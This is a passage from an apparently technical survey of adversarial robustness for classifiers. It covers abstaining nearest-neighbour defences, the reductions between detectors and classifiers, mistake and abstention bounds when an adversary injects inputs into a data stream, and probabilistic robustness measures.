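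The table gives the bound for 50,000 training points (the size of the CIFAR-10 training set), with c = 1 and a threshold of r/2.

| Feature dimensions n₂ | Adversary's dimensions n₃ | Bound on the error probability |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴⁹ |
| 512 | 256 | 1.5 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| 512 | 384 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 157 |

The last two bounds exceed 1, so they don't limit the probability. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee with ten feature dimensions, but with 512 an adversary confined to a line has almost no chance of succeeding.

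The later version of the theorem adds a term m·c₀^(n₂−n₃), where c₀ is another unspecified constant below 1. With n₂ = 512 and n₃ = 1, this term would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ for c₀ = 0.9 but 294 for c₀ = 0.99, so the figures for n₃ = 256 and 384 are only illustrations. For n₃ = 1, Balcan and colleagues prove a bound without either constant, m(τ/r)^(n₂−1), which is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰ in 512 dimensions and 98 in ten dimensions.

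More training data can make this classifier less robust, because each added point of another class is one more that the adversary might reach. If balls of radius τ around the training points cover a whole sphere around the input, every line through the input hits one of the balls. Balcan and colleagues suggest using a random subsample in such cases. In the ten-dimensional example, the learner would have to keep only about 50 of the 50,000 points to bring the cleaner bound down to 10%, and would then abstain far more often.

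The directions need not be perfectly random. If no set of subspaces is more than K times as likely as under a uniform choice, the error probability is at most K times the uniform bound. In 512 dimensions this bound stays tiny even for K = 10¹⁰⁰, but a K that large still allows little steering. If τ is half of r, an attacker who can steer within 30 degrees of a training point of another class gets within τ of it, and a cone that wide contains less than one direction in 10¹⁵³.

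### How often the classifier abstains

A low abstention rate requires a training point within τ of almost every ordinary input. Balcan and colleagues express the amount of data this takes through the doubling dimension d of the features, defined so that doubling the radius of a ball around any data point multiplies its probability by at most 2ᵈ. If D is the largest distance between two feature vectors, then

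(2D/τ)ᵈ · (d·log(4D/τ) + log(1/β))

training points are enough for every input to have a neighbour within τ, with probability at least 1 − β over the choice of training points.

For D = 5τ and β = 0.01, this is about 1,060 points if d is 2, but about 350 billion if d is 10. The defence therefore needs features that fill only a few dimensions of a high-dimensional space. A random line is unlikely to hit anything in such a space, and ordinary inputs stay close to the training data because the features fill so few of its dimensions. Tight clusters, one or several per class, would satisfy both requirements.

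### Learning the threshold from data

Raising τ can only increase the robust error and can only lower the abstention rate. At τ = 0 the classifier never errs and never answers, and with an unlimited τ it becomes ordinary nearest neighbour. Balcan and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises

robust error + price × abstention rate.

At a price of 0.5, for example, the learner accepts up to two extra points of abstention to remove one point of robust error.

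The usual way to tune the threshold τ is to try a grid or a random selection of values and keep the best, but this does not guarantee a result close to the optimum. It is risky because the abstention rate falls in jumps as τ increases. Each time τ passes the distance between a test input and its nearest training point, the classifier starts to answer that input. If many of these distances are almost equal, a tiny change in τ can greatly change the abstention rate, and a grid may miss the best value.

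On a single test set, a learner who could compute the robust error exactly would only need to try one threshold per test input, because the abstention rate changes only at those thresholds. Choosing a threshold for future inputs, perhaps from related tasks with different data, is harder. Balcan and colleagues treat this as online learning. In each of T rounds, the learner draws a threshold at random, favouring those that would have had the lowest loss so far. It then receives a batch of labelled inputs and computes the loss that every threshold would have had on them. This is a version of Hedge for a continuous range of options.

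The method has low regret because few jumps in the abstention rate fall within any narrow range of thresholds. This holds if the density of the data is bounded above, which spreads out the distances between test inputs and training points. The robust error changes gradually as long as τ is small compared with the distance between classes. Under these conditions, the regret is of order √(n₂TL), where L is a logarithm involving the batch size, the training set and the density bound.

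The average loss per round therefore approaches that of the best fixed threshold, but the guaranteed convergence is slow. With n₂ = 512 and L = 20, the average excess falls to 0.1 after about a million batches, ignoring constants. The learner must also evaluate the robust error against random subspaces, so a threshold tuned this way suits only that adversary.

The best threshold depends heavily on the data. Balcan and colleagues analysed a two-dimensional example in which each class fills a short line segment and the segments are far apart. As the number of training points, m, grows, the best threshold shrinks almost in proportion to 1/m. If there are too few points and the penalty for abstaining is small, the best threshold is zero, and the classifier should always abstain.

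### Results on CIFAR-10

Balcan and colleagues tested the defence on 512-dimensional features from ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. They trained the network by contrastive learning, which pulls the features of matching pictures together and pushes other features apart. Matching pictures are randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of the same original in the self-supervised version, and pictures of the same class in the supervised version.

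The adversary could move each picture's features only along one random line. An exact optimisation found a wrongly labelled point on that line whenever one existed, so no better search along the line could have raised the measured errors. Linear classifiers on the same features had clean errors of 8.9% (self-supervised) and 5.6% (supervised), and both had robust errors of 100%.

The table gives the results for the thresholded classifier. All figures, including the errors, are percentages of the whole test set, not just of the pictures the classifier answered.

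| Training | Separation distance b | Threshold τ | Clean error | Robust error | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 0 | 3.0 | 15.4 | 40.7 | 2.2 |
| Self-supervised | 0 | 2.0 | 14.3 | 26.2 | 28.7 |
| Self-supervised | 0.9τ | 3.0 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 12.9 |
| Self-supervised | 0.9τ | 2.0 | 10.0 | 17.7 | 29.9 |
| Self-supervised | τ | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 33.4 |
| Self-supervised | τ | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 49.9 |
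| Supervised | 0 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 60.5 | 0.0 |
| Supervised | 0 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 33.4 | 0.0 |
| Supervised | 0.9τ | 3.0 | 6.2 | 18.9 | 0.0 |
| Supervised | 0.9τ | 2.0 | 5.6 | 22.0 | 0.1 |
| Supervised | τ | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 10.6 |
| Supervised | τ | 2.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 3.3 |

The 2020 paper and the journal version report the same figures. If an abstention counts as much as a robust error, the best supervised setting is the last row, with 4.8% robust error and 3.3% abstention. It labels 92.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, only 1.8 points fewer than the linear classifier. The best self-supervised setting under the same weighting is much worse, with 9.4% robust error and 12.9% abstention. If an abstention counts for less than 0.4 of a robust error, the self-supervised setting with 1.2% robust error and 33.4% abstention is better than that one.

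Supervised training gave a higher robust error than self-supervised training in every matching pair of rows, but far fewer abstentions. At similar abstention rates, supervised training gave the lower robust error. The supervised classifier had a robust error of 2.8% with 10.6% abstention, compared with 9.4% for the self-supervised classifier with 12.9% abstention.

Deleting training points matters more in this experiment than the threshold alone. By the bound for n₃ = 1, a picture whose nearest training point of another class is 1.1τ away has a robust error probability below 10⁻¹⁶. Nearly all the measured errors must therefore come from pictures with a training point of another class closer than that. With supervised training, τ = 3.0 and no deletion, at least 60% of test pictures have one. A few stray points of the wrong class inside a large cluster could cause this. Removing them and their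 neighbours cuts the robust error to 2.8%, but leaves gaps where the classifier abstains.

A system with a low robust error may still not work under attack, because the adversary can always force a "don't know" on any picture it attacks by moving the features so far along the line that no training point is within τ. As with randomised smoothing, whether this is harmless depends on what happens to unanswered inputs.

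### Attackers limited by distance

These results do not apply to an attacker who can choose any pixel changes within a radius ε. The experiment moved the features directly along random lines without altering any pictures, whereas an attacker who alters pixels can search for a direction. For very small changes, a network is roughly linear, and a linear map from the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture to 512 features can in general reach every direction in feature space. Then n₃ would equal n₂, and the bound would give no guarantee. Balcan and colleagues accept that no defence works against an adversary who can move the features any distance in every direction.

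Abstention has a drawback against other adversaries too. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) studied two-class problems with a fixed decision boundary and a region, chosen by the designer, where the classifier abstains. Their nominal error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier mislabels or abstains on. Their adversarial error counts only wrong labels on altered inputs. They proved that enlarging the abstention region always raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error, whatever the adversary does.

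In the earlier example of two bell curves with means −1 and 1 and a threshold at 0, the nominal error is 15.9%, and an attacker who shifts inputs by 0.5 causes an adversarial error of 30.9%. If the classifier abstains between −0.5 and 0.5, the nominal error rises to 30.9% and the adversarial error falls to 15.9%. Wrong labels on unaltered inputs also fall, from 15.9% to 6.7%, so the whole increase in nominal error comes from abstentions.

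The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, since only the nominal error penalises abstention. Abstaining on an unaltered input raises the nominal error if the classifier would have labelled the input correctly, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Abstaining on an altered input lowers the adversarial error if the classifier would have labelled the input wrongly, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The theorem does not determine how steep the trade-off is. In Balcan and colleagues' supervised setting it was very gentle, with 3.3% abstention for a robust error of 4.8%. Al Makdah and colleagues also found a trade-off on MNIST, which has ten classes.

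In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved a much stronger limit for attackers who can move an input by at most ε. A detector here is a classifier that may reject inputs. It is robust on a picture if it labels the unaltered picture correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Rejecting the unaltered picture counts as a failure, so a detector that rejects everything is not robust on any picture.

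Any such detector can be turned into a classifier that always answers and is robust at radius ε/2, with at least the same robust accuracy. The classifier first runs the detector on its input z. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns it. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches the ball of radius ε/2 around z for any point that the detector labels, and returns that point's label.

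Suppose the detector is robust on the original picture x, and the attacker has moved it by at most ε/2 to reach z. The search always finds a point, because x itself is in the ball and the detector labels it. Any point the search finds is within ε/2 of z, which is within ε/2 of x, so the point is within ε of x. The detector never gives a wrong label there, so the classifier's answer is correct. The argument works for any distance measure. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct about half as many.

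Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 becomes a detector robust at ε if it rejects every input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2. In the bell-curve example, the threshold classifier has a robust error of 30.9% at a radius of 0.5. With the abstention band from −0.5 to 0.5, it fails on the same 30.9% of inputs at a radius of 1, where a classifier without abstention would fail on 50%. Abstention lowers clean accuracy, because the detector correctly labels only those unaltered inputs on which the original classifier was robust.

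Against norm-bounded attackers, abstention can at most double the radius for a given robust accuracy, if computation is unlimited. Against random directions, it reduced robust error from 100% to 4.8%. The two results are compatible because Tramèr's argument halves the attacker's radius, which is impossible when the attacker can move any distance. If the 4.8% held for pixel changes of up to 8/255, the detector in the last row of the table would be robust on about 92% of pictures. That would imply a classifier with 92% robust accuracy at 4/255, but Tramèr gives about 79% as the best result at the time without extra data.

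Tramèr applied the same check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known, though none of those papers claimed this. Later attacks completely broke many of the defences. Results backed by proofs instead of attacks agreed well with the theorem. For example, one certified detector for CIFAR-10 came within 3% of the provable error that the reduction predicts from the best certified classifier.

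Limits on classifiers also apply to detectors at twice the radius. In Tsipras and colleagues' toy task, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy at a radius of 0.06, so a detector with the same clean accuracy is robust on at most 19% of inputs at a radius of 0.12. (Tramèr's paper gives half the radius here, but the theorem yields double.) Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust classification needs more training data, and this result also extends to detectors.

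The reduction's weak point is that it has to search a ball for a point the detector accepts, which nobody can do reliably for a deep network. Detection might therefore still be easier than classification for systems that are practical to run. Tramèr replies that no known method turns extra computation into robustness, and that the evidence suggests data is the bottleneck. The reduction needs no extra data, so a surprisingly good detector should arouse as much suspicion as a surprisingly good classifier.

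Rejection also depends on how well a model's confidence predicts its errors under attack. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) points out that adversarial training does not ensure this, and that robust accuracy can improve while the ranking of inputs by uncertainty gets worse. Suppose one model labels 60% of attacked pictures correctly but is equally confident about all of them, while another labels only 50% correctly but is always less confident when it is wrong. If each answers only the half it is most confident about, the more accurate model is wrong on 40% of its answers and the other on none. The paper's training method, EV-AT, therefore adds a loss term that aligns the model's evidence for each label on clean and attacked copies of a picture. It aims to minimise the error rate among accepted inputs while the model still answers a set share of attacked ones.

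## Abstention when an adversary inserts inputs into a random stream

Attackers often have no reason to keep their changes small. For example, people get explicit images past automatic filters with conspicuous changes, such as a large coloured rectangle laid over the picture. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) therefore drops the perturbation radius and lets the adversary submit any input. It proves that a learner can still make few mistakes if it may abstain and can see the unlabelled test inputs before it answers.

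### Arbitrary inputs in a batch

The learner trains a classifier h on n labelled inputs from some distribution. Then n test inputs are drawn at random from the same distribution, and the adversary, which knows h and the learner's algorithm, replaces as many of them as it likes. The learner receives the test set without labels and decides which inputs to answer. Every mistake counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the adversary did not replace the input.

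A learner that could not abstain would have to label inputs unlike anything in its training data. If it could abstain but had to choose which inputs to answer before seeing the test set, the adversary could find an input it answers incorrectly and submit that input n times.

The algorithm, Rejectron, searches for inputs that the training data do not settle:

1. Train h on the labelled inputs.
2. Look for another classifier c in the class H that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on more than a share κ of the test set, not counting inputs already rejected.
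3. If there is one, reject every input on which c and h disagree and go back to step 2. Otherwise, use h to answer whatever remains.

Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the correct labelling function belongs to H, so it agrees with h on the training inputs. If h mislabelled answered inputs making up more than a share κ of the test set, the correct function would qualify as c, and the search would continue. The algorithm never rejects a training input, so it also rejects few of the test inputs that the adversary did not replace, since these come from the same distribution.

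With the best choice of κ, the share of mistakes and the share of wrongly rejected inputs are each at most about √((2d/n)·log₂(2n)), where d is the VC dimension of H. For d = 10 and n = 1,000,000, this bound is 2.0%, and the algorithm needs at most 48 searches. Ordinary learning has a much smaller error, of order d/n, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that √(d/n) is the best possible order in this setting for some classes, even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs.

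They also ran small experiments on handwritten lower-case letters. In one, the adversary filled the test set with copies of letters that the classifier got wrong. In another, the test set included capitals, which the training set lacked. A variant of Rejectron that chooses its rejections without labels achieved high accuracy and rejected mostly the adversary's letters and the capitals.

### One input at a time

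Many systems have to answer each input as it arrives. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, defined an online version of the problem. Before the first round, the adversary fixes a distribution and a correct labelling function from H. Each of the T rounds then has three steps:

1. The adversary either inserts an input of its choice or lets chance draw one from the distribution. It has to decide before it sees the draw.
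2. The learner sees the input, but not where it came from, and predicts a label or abstains.
3. The learner sees the correct label.

Mistakes count against the learner on every round, but abstentions count only on random inputs, where they are called wrongful below. The adversary may insert any number of inputs. The learner is never told which inputs were random, so it cannot compute its own score afterwards, as Heinzler (2025) points out in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*.

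Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give an example that fits these rules well. A processor can guess which way a program will branch and start work early, or it can wait. A wrong guess wastes computation, and waiting on an ordinary program gives up a speed-up. Waiting on a malicious program leaves the processor no worse off than one that never guesses. In every case, the processor soon learns which branch was correct.

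Abstention defeats an adversary who bisects the unit interval to fool a threshold classifier. A learner that answers only when all thresholds that fit the past labels agree never makes a mistake, and it can abstain on the adversary's inputs without penalty. Among the first n random inputs, only the nearest one on each side of the correct threshold can lie in the gap left by the others. Each of the n is equally likely to have come last, so the nth random input causes a wrongful abstention with probability at most 2/n. Over a million rounds, the expected number of wrongful abstentions is at most about 29.

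The same rule fails for intervals. If the positive inputs lie in some unknown interval and every label so far is negative, a tiny interval around any new input would still fit the data, so the learner abstains forever. To do better, it has to risk some mistakes and make sure it learns a lot from each.

### When the learner knows the distribution

Knowing the distribution of the random inputs helps less directly than one might expect. For example, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty use a finite list of stand-ins for the classifiers in H. That approach fails here because an adversary who can insert exact inputs would choose the ones on which the stand-ins are wrong.

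Goel and colleagues instead measure how much the learner still has to find out. Let V be the set of classifiers in H that fit the labels seen so far. V shatters a group of inputs if the classifiers in V can label the group in every possible way, and the shattering probability Pₖ(V) is the probability that V shatters k fresh random inputs. For example, P₁ is the probability that classifiers in V disagree about a random input.

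When an input x arrives, the learner calculates what Pₖ would become under each possible label for x. If both values are at least 60% of the current Pₖ, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value. If the prediction is wrong, Pₖ falls to the smaller value, so every mistake cuts Pₖ by at least 40%.

This rule seldom abstains on random inputs. If V can shatter the same k inputs whichever label x has, then it can shatter those k inputs together with x. The two values therefore add up to at most Pₖ plus the probability that V shatters x together with k random inputs. When x is also random, this probability is Pₖ₊₁ on average. The rule abstains only if this probability is at least 20% of Pₖ, which happens with probability at most 5Pₖ₊₁/Pₖ.

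The learner starts at k = d, where Pₖ₊₁ is zero because no group of d + 1 inputs can be shattered. Once Pₖ falls to T⁻ᵏ, the learner moves down to k − 1, where the ratio Pₖ/Pₖ₋₁ is then at most 1/T. Each level below d adds at most about five wrongful abstentions, and the total stays below 6d. The bound on mistakes is weaker, because each level allows a number of mistakes proportional to k·log T, which adds up to order d²·log T. For d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, the totals are at most about 1,500 mistakes and 60 wrongful abstentions.

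Goel and colleagues conjectured that the dependence on d should be linear. Blanchard and colleagues proved it by combining all the levels into one weighted potential:

Θ(V) = P₀(V) + β·P₁(V) + β²·P₂(V) + … + βᵈ·P_d(V).

P₀ is 1 as long as some classifier fits the labels, and β is a number that the learner chooses. The learner abstains if both possible labels would leave more than three quarters of Θ, and otherwise predicts the label that leaves more. Each mistake multiplies Θ by at most 3/4. Since Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ and never drops below 1, the number of mistakes is at most

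d·log(1 + β) / log(4/3).

The weights also keep wrongful abstentions rare. At level k, the extra term for a random x averages βᵏPₖ₊₁, which is 1/β times the next term of Θ. The extra terms therefore sum to at most Θ/β on average. Abstaining requires this sum to exceed Θ/2, so the probability of abstaining on a random input is at most 2/β, and the expected number of wrongful abstentions is at most 2T/β.

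With d = 10 and β = T = 1,000,000, the limits are about 480 mistakes and two expected wrongful abstentions. A smaller β lowers the limit on mistakes but raises the limit on abstentions. With β = 1,000 and the same d and T, the limits are about 240 mistakes and 2,000 expected wrongful abstentions.

These figures require very precise knowledge of the distribution. At β = 1,000,000, the weight on P₁₀ is 10⁶⁰, so even a shattering probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ matters. Edelman and Goel (2026) note in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that estimating such quantities naively would take a number of samples that grows like T to a power proportional to d.

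### The price of not knowing

Edelman and Goel proved that a learner who does not know the distribution must sometimes make on the order of √T errors, counting both mistakes and wrongful abstentions, even when the VC dimension d is 1. Their construction uses the nodes of a tree as inputs. For T = 1,000,000, the tree could have about 1,000 levels, with 1,000 children per node. Each classifier corresponds to one path from the root to a leaf, and labels the nodes on that path positive and all others negative. The VC dimension is 1 because no classifier can label two nodes on different branches positive, or label a node positive if it labels one above it negative.

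The adversary picks a path at random and divides the rounds into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. In each block, the inputs are random children of one node on the path, and exactly one of these children is positive. The next block uses the children of that positive child. One block, chosen at random, contains the genuine random inputs. The adversary inserts the inputs in all the other blocks, and these look exactly like the genuine ones.

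Suppose a child appears for the first time, and the positive child of its block has not appeared yet. If the learner abstains, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the block is the genuine one and the abstention is wrongful. If it predicts, even the safest guess, "negative", has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. A constant share of the million rounds are like this, so the expected number of errors is on the order of 1,000. A learner that knew the distribution could identify the genuine block and abstain on everything else without penalty.

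Yu and Blanchard (2026) used a related tree in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* to show that accepting more errors of one kind only partly solves the problem. For any α from 0 to 1, some adversary forces either T^α/32 expected mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 expected wrongful abstentions over T rounds. With α = 2/3 and a million rounds, that means at least 312 expected mistakes or 50 expected wrongful abstentions. Knowing the distribution lowers the limits for the same class to 48 mistakes and two wrongful abstentions.

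### Counting what the past leaves open

If the learner uses past inputs in place of the distribution, the adversary can distort its estimates, because the adversary chose some of those inputs. Suppose the learner estimates P₁ by removing each past input in turn and checking whether the remaining labels still determine its label. The adversary can insert many copies of one input. The label of any copy determines the labels of the others, so the estimated share of undetermined inputs falls towards zero, although the learner has learned nothing new about the random inputs.

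Goel and colleagues avoided this for classes of VC dimension 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles, with errors of order √(T·log T) for a fixed dimension. Yu and Blanchard gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension. Their algorithm tries every small set of past rounds as a guess at which inputs were random, runs a learner on each guess and combines the answers. Up to constants and logarithms, it makes at most T^(3α) mistakes and d²T^(1−α) wrongful abstentions, for α up to 1/3. At d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, the bound on wrongful abstentions guarantees nothing, because it is always at least the total number of rounds.

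Blanchard and colleagues solved the problem by counting undetermined groups of past inputs without dividing by the length of the record. A group is undetermined if all the labels outside it still allow every possible labelling of the group. Each undetermined group of k inputs adds βᵏ to the potential, where β is now a small number. Inserted copies cannot dilute this sum. The rule for abstaining is unchanged.

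A new input raises this potential by a factor of at most 1 + β, and a mistake cuts it by at least a quarter. Since the potential never falls below 1, the number of mistakes is at most roughly βT/log(4/3). To bound the abstentions, Blanchard and colleagues count the past inputs that would have made the learner abstain if they had come last, and prove that there are never more than about 2d/β. The random inputs are equally likely to have arrived in any order, so the ith of them causes an abstention with probability at most about 2d/(βi). Summing over the rounds gives an expected number of abstentions of order at most (d/β)·log T. The final version gives older inputs more weight, which removes the logarithm.

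For any α with 0 ≤ α < 1, the learner makes at most order T^α mistakes and order dT^(1−α) wrongful abstentions. The product of these two bounds is dT. A matching lower bound shows that, for some classes of each VC dimension d, no learner can reduce this product by more than a constant factor.

For d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, the product dT is ten million. Ignoring constants, the learner can make 1,000 mistakes and 10,000 wrongful abstentions, or the reverse. The two are equal at √(dT), or about 3,160 each. With constants included, the proof for the simpler version without age weights gives limits at this balanced setting of about 10,900 mistakes and 39,000 wrongful abstentions, or 1.1% and 3.9% of the rounds.

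Rejectron's errors follow the same curve up to logarithmic factors, because in a batch of n inputs its number of mistakes times its number of wrongful rejections is about dn. So a learner loses nothing in order of magnitude by starting without a clean training set and answering one input at a time, provided it sees the correct labels as it goes.

### Adaptive adversaries, hidden labels and arbitrary labels

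The argument about arrival order works only against oblivious adversaries. An adaptive adversary reacts to earlier random inputs, so changing their order would change what it inserts. For this case, Blanchard and colleagues return to guessing which past inputs were random. They also need the class to have a finite reduction dimension D, which means that fixing a few labels can produce only a limited variety of smaller classes.

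Linear classifiers meet this condition. With p input features, the learner makes at most order T^α + p⁵·log⁵T mistakes and p⁵T^(1−α)·log⁵T wrongful abstentions. But log⁵T is about 500,000 at a million rounds, so these bounds are informative only for far longer streams. For linear classifiers in the plane, Edelman and Goel bound the total number of errors at order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Whether a learner can cope with adaptive adversaries for every class of finite VC dimension is an open question.

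If the distribution is known, adaptive adversaries and missing labels are not a problem, because the potential learner updates V only after mistakes, and a mistake always reveals the label. If it is unknown, hiding the labels after abstentions creates a selection problem, because the learner then collects labels only from inputs it chose to answer, which are no longer a random sample. Blanchard and colleagues' learner keeps every input without its label, uses labels only after mistakes, and restarts V at regular intervals. Against oblivious adversaries, this adds at most on the order of d·log³(2T) wrongful abstentions. That is negligible in the long run, but at d = 10 and T = 1,000,000 it is about 30,000, ten times the balanced figure.

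All these learners require some classifier in H to fit every label. Heinzler gave the first analysis with random label noise, but it covers only thresholds. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) lets the adversary choose every label freely and compares the learner's mistakes with those of the best classifier in H.

His method uses brackets, which are pairs of classifiers with some member of H between them. That member must give the same label as the pair wherever the two classifiers agree, and the bracket abstains wherever they disagree. The learner periodically builds a collection of brackets that do not abstain on any past input. These inputs include all the earlier random ones, so a new random input is unlikely to fall where a bracket abstains, however many inputs the adversary has inserted. In each round the learner follows a randomly chosen bracket, and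 it becomes less likely to choose brackets that have erred.

If N is the number of brackets needed, the learner makes at most about √(T^(1+α)·log N) more mistakes than the best classifier. It wrongly abstains at most about T^(1−α) times, plus a term that grows only with log²T. With α = 1/3, both limits are of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms and factors that depend on the class. When some classifier fits all the labels, the limit on mistakes drops to T^α·log N. The guarantees hold against adaptive adversaries, and similar guarantees hold when labels are hidden.

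Linear classifiers with nine features have VC dimension 10. For these classifiers, over a million rounds with α = 1/3, Montasser's bounds are about 14,400 mistakes if the labels are consistent and 120,000 excess mistakes if they are arbitrary. The bound on wrongful abstentions is about 44,000 in both cases. These figures ignore constants, but they are far better than the bound from reduction dimension.

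The table omits constants in every row except the second. It also omits logarithms in the row for Yu and Blanchard and the row for Edelman and Goel. B is the VC dimension of the classifiers that form the brackets.

| Distribution | Adversary | Classes | Mistakes | Wrongful abstentions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Adaptive | Any with finite d | d²·log T | d | Goel and colleagues |
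| Known | Adaptive | Any with finite d | d·log(1 + β)/log(4/3) | 2T/β | Blanchard and colleagues |
| Unknown | Adaptive | d = 1 | √(T·log T) | √(T·log T) | Goel and colleagues |
| Unknown | Oblivious | Any with finite d | T^(3α), α ≤ 1/3 | d²T^(1−α) | Yu and Blanchard |
| Unknown | Oblivious | Any with finite d | T^α | dT^(1−α) | Blanchard and colleagues |
| Unknown | Adaptive | Finite reduction dimension D | T^α + d²D·log⁴T | d²D·T^(1−α)·log⁴T | Blanchard and colleagues |
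| Unknown | Adaptive | Linear, two features | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | Edelman and Goel |
| Unknown, arbitrary labels | Adaptive | Any with suitable brackets | √(T^(1+α)·log N) above the best classifier | T^(1−α) + B·log²T | Montasser |
| Unknown, lower bound | Oblivious | Some class for each d | T^α, or else the next column | dT^(1−α) | Blanchard and colleagues |

### How realistic are the assumptions?

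The most demanding assumption is that inserted inputs carry correct labels. It holds for the branching processor, because the program computes the answer, and it may hold for a medical system that later receives a confirmed diagnosis. It is doubtful for a spam filter that learns from user reports, since spammers can file reports too. A single false label can ruin the learners that rely on this assumption, because after a mistake they permanently discard every classifier that contradicts the revealed label, including the correct one if the label is false.

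Montasser's guarantee still holds when some labels are false, but each false label weakens it. If an adversary inserts 100,000 inputs with false labels, the correct classifier is counted as making 100,000 mistakes. The bound then allows the learner to make as many, plus the excess, and some of them may fall on random inputs. Noise also weakens guarantees in the batch setting. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best classifier has an error rate of η, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of mistakes and wrongful rejections below order √η. A 1% error rate can thus lead to a combined rate of about 10%.

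Letting a learner abstain on inserted inputs without penalty is reasonable when attackers supply them. But the model treats any input from outside the original distribution as inserted, including inputs from honest users whom the training data left out. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method in such cases and give the example of commercial face classifiers that were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because the training data contained mostly light-skinned ones. A learner that abstained on all those faces would score perfectly on them. The researchers recommend collecting more diverse data instead.

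The guarantees also limit only the total number of errors, so they don't protect any particular input. Edelman and Goel contrast their setting with data poisoning, in which an attacker adds many correctly labelled examples to cause a mistake on one chosen test input. Without abstention, that attack can succeed even against linear classifiers in the plane. In the injection model, the attacker may still cause that mistake, but it counts as only one error in T rounds.

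The VC dimension is a serious obstacle for practical models. If it is one million, it takes 100 million labelled rounds, even ignoring constants, to bring mistakes and wrongful abstentions down to 10% each. Montasser's results cover neural networks, but only those whose units output 0 or 1, and the bounds grow with the complexity of the network.

Computation is an even bigger obstacle. Evaluating the potentials generally takes time exponential in d. A record of a million inputs contains about 10⁵³ groups of ten, and the learner would have to identify which of them are undetermined. Rejectron avoids this because it only has to search repeatedly for a classifier with few errors, which resembles ordinary training. However, the proof requires the search to find the best classifier, and this is not guaranteed for a deep network. Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether any online learner could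 work using only such searches.

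## Robustness to most perturbations instead of all

Probabilistic robustness applies to one input at a time and requires the model to label all but a small share of that input's perturbed copies correctly. This suits disturbances such as sensor noise, which nobody has chosen in order to cause an error. In the injection model, by contrast, a learner makes few errors over a long stream of inputs, but an attacker may still choose which input it gets wrong.

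### The probability of failure

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) measures robustness as a probability. The method starts with a trained network, a probability distribution over inputs and a number that indicates how close the network is to failing. For an image classifier, this number can be the highest wrong-label score minus the correct label's score, which is negative when the classifier is right and zero or more when it fails. The failure probability is the chance that this number is at least zero for an input drawn from the distribution, and probabilistic robustness is one minus that chance.

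Webb and colleagues give two reasons for estimating the probability that a network fails instead of certifying that it never does. First, a search for counterexamples shows only whether one exists, so it does not distinguish a network that fails on half of all perturbations from one that fails on one in a billion. Second, large networks are hard to verify, and some will almost certainly have failures. A network that recognises objects in front of a self-driving car is one example, and its manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to sell.

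The distribution does not have to describe small perturbations. In one of their examples, a network steers an unmanned aircraft away from a second aircraft. The distribution covers the positions and speeds of both, and a failure is a steering decision that leads to a collision.

In the earlier threshold example, with input 0.98 and uniform shifts between −1 and 1, probabilistic robustness is 99% and worst-case robustness is zero.

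Two common scores summarize these probabilities over a whole test set. The first is their average. The second, which comes from Robey and colleagues and is called probabilistic accuracy below, is the share of test inputs whose probabilistic robustness is at least 1 − ρ, where the tolerance ρ is the share of perturbations on which the classifier is allowed to fail.

The two scores can rank models differently. Suppose model A fails on 1% of the perturbations of every picture, while model B fails on every perturbation of 1% of pictures and never on the rest. Both have an average accuracy of 99%. At ρ = 0.01, A has a probabilistic accuracy of 100% and B has 99%. At ρ = 0.005, A drops to zero and B stays at 99%.

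### Between the average and the maximum

The tolerance ρ also defines a training objective. Robey and colleagues replace the maximum loss over perturbations with the smallest number u that the loss exceeds for at most a fraction ρ of the perturbations. At ρ = 0.05, for example, u is the 95th percentile of the losses.

As ρ falls to zero, u approaches the maximum loss, except that failures of probability zero, such as one at a single isolated point, don't affect it. At ρ = 1/2, u is the median loss. Symmetric noise alone does not make the median loss equal the average loss, although Robey and colleagues equate the two in that case. In the threshold example, the noise is symmetric, but the median loss is 0 and the average is 0.01.

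Rice and colleagues had earlier proposed a different scale, which raises each loss to a power q, averages the results over random perturbations and takes the qth root:

(E over δ of ℓ(h(x + δ), y)^q)^(1/q).

When q = 1, this measure is the average loss. Larger values of q give more weight to high losses, and as q grows without limit, the measure approaches the maximum loss, again ignoring failures of probability zero. The table shows the measure when the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

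| Failure probability | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = 10 | q = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
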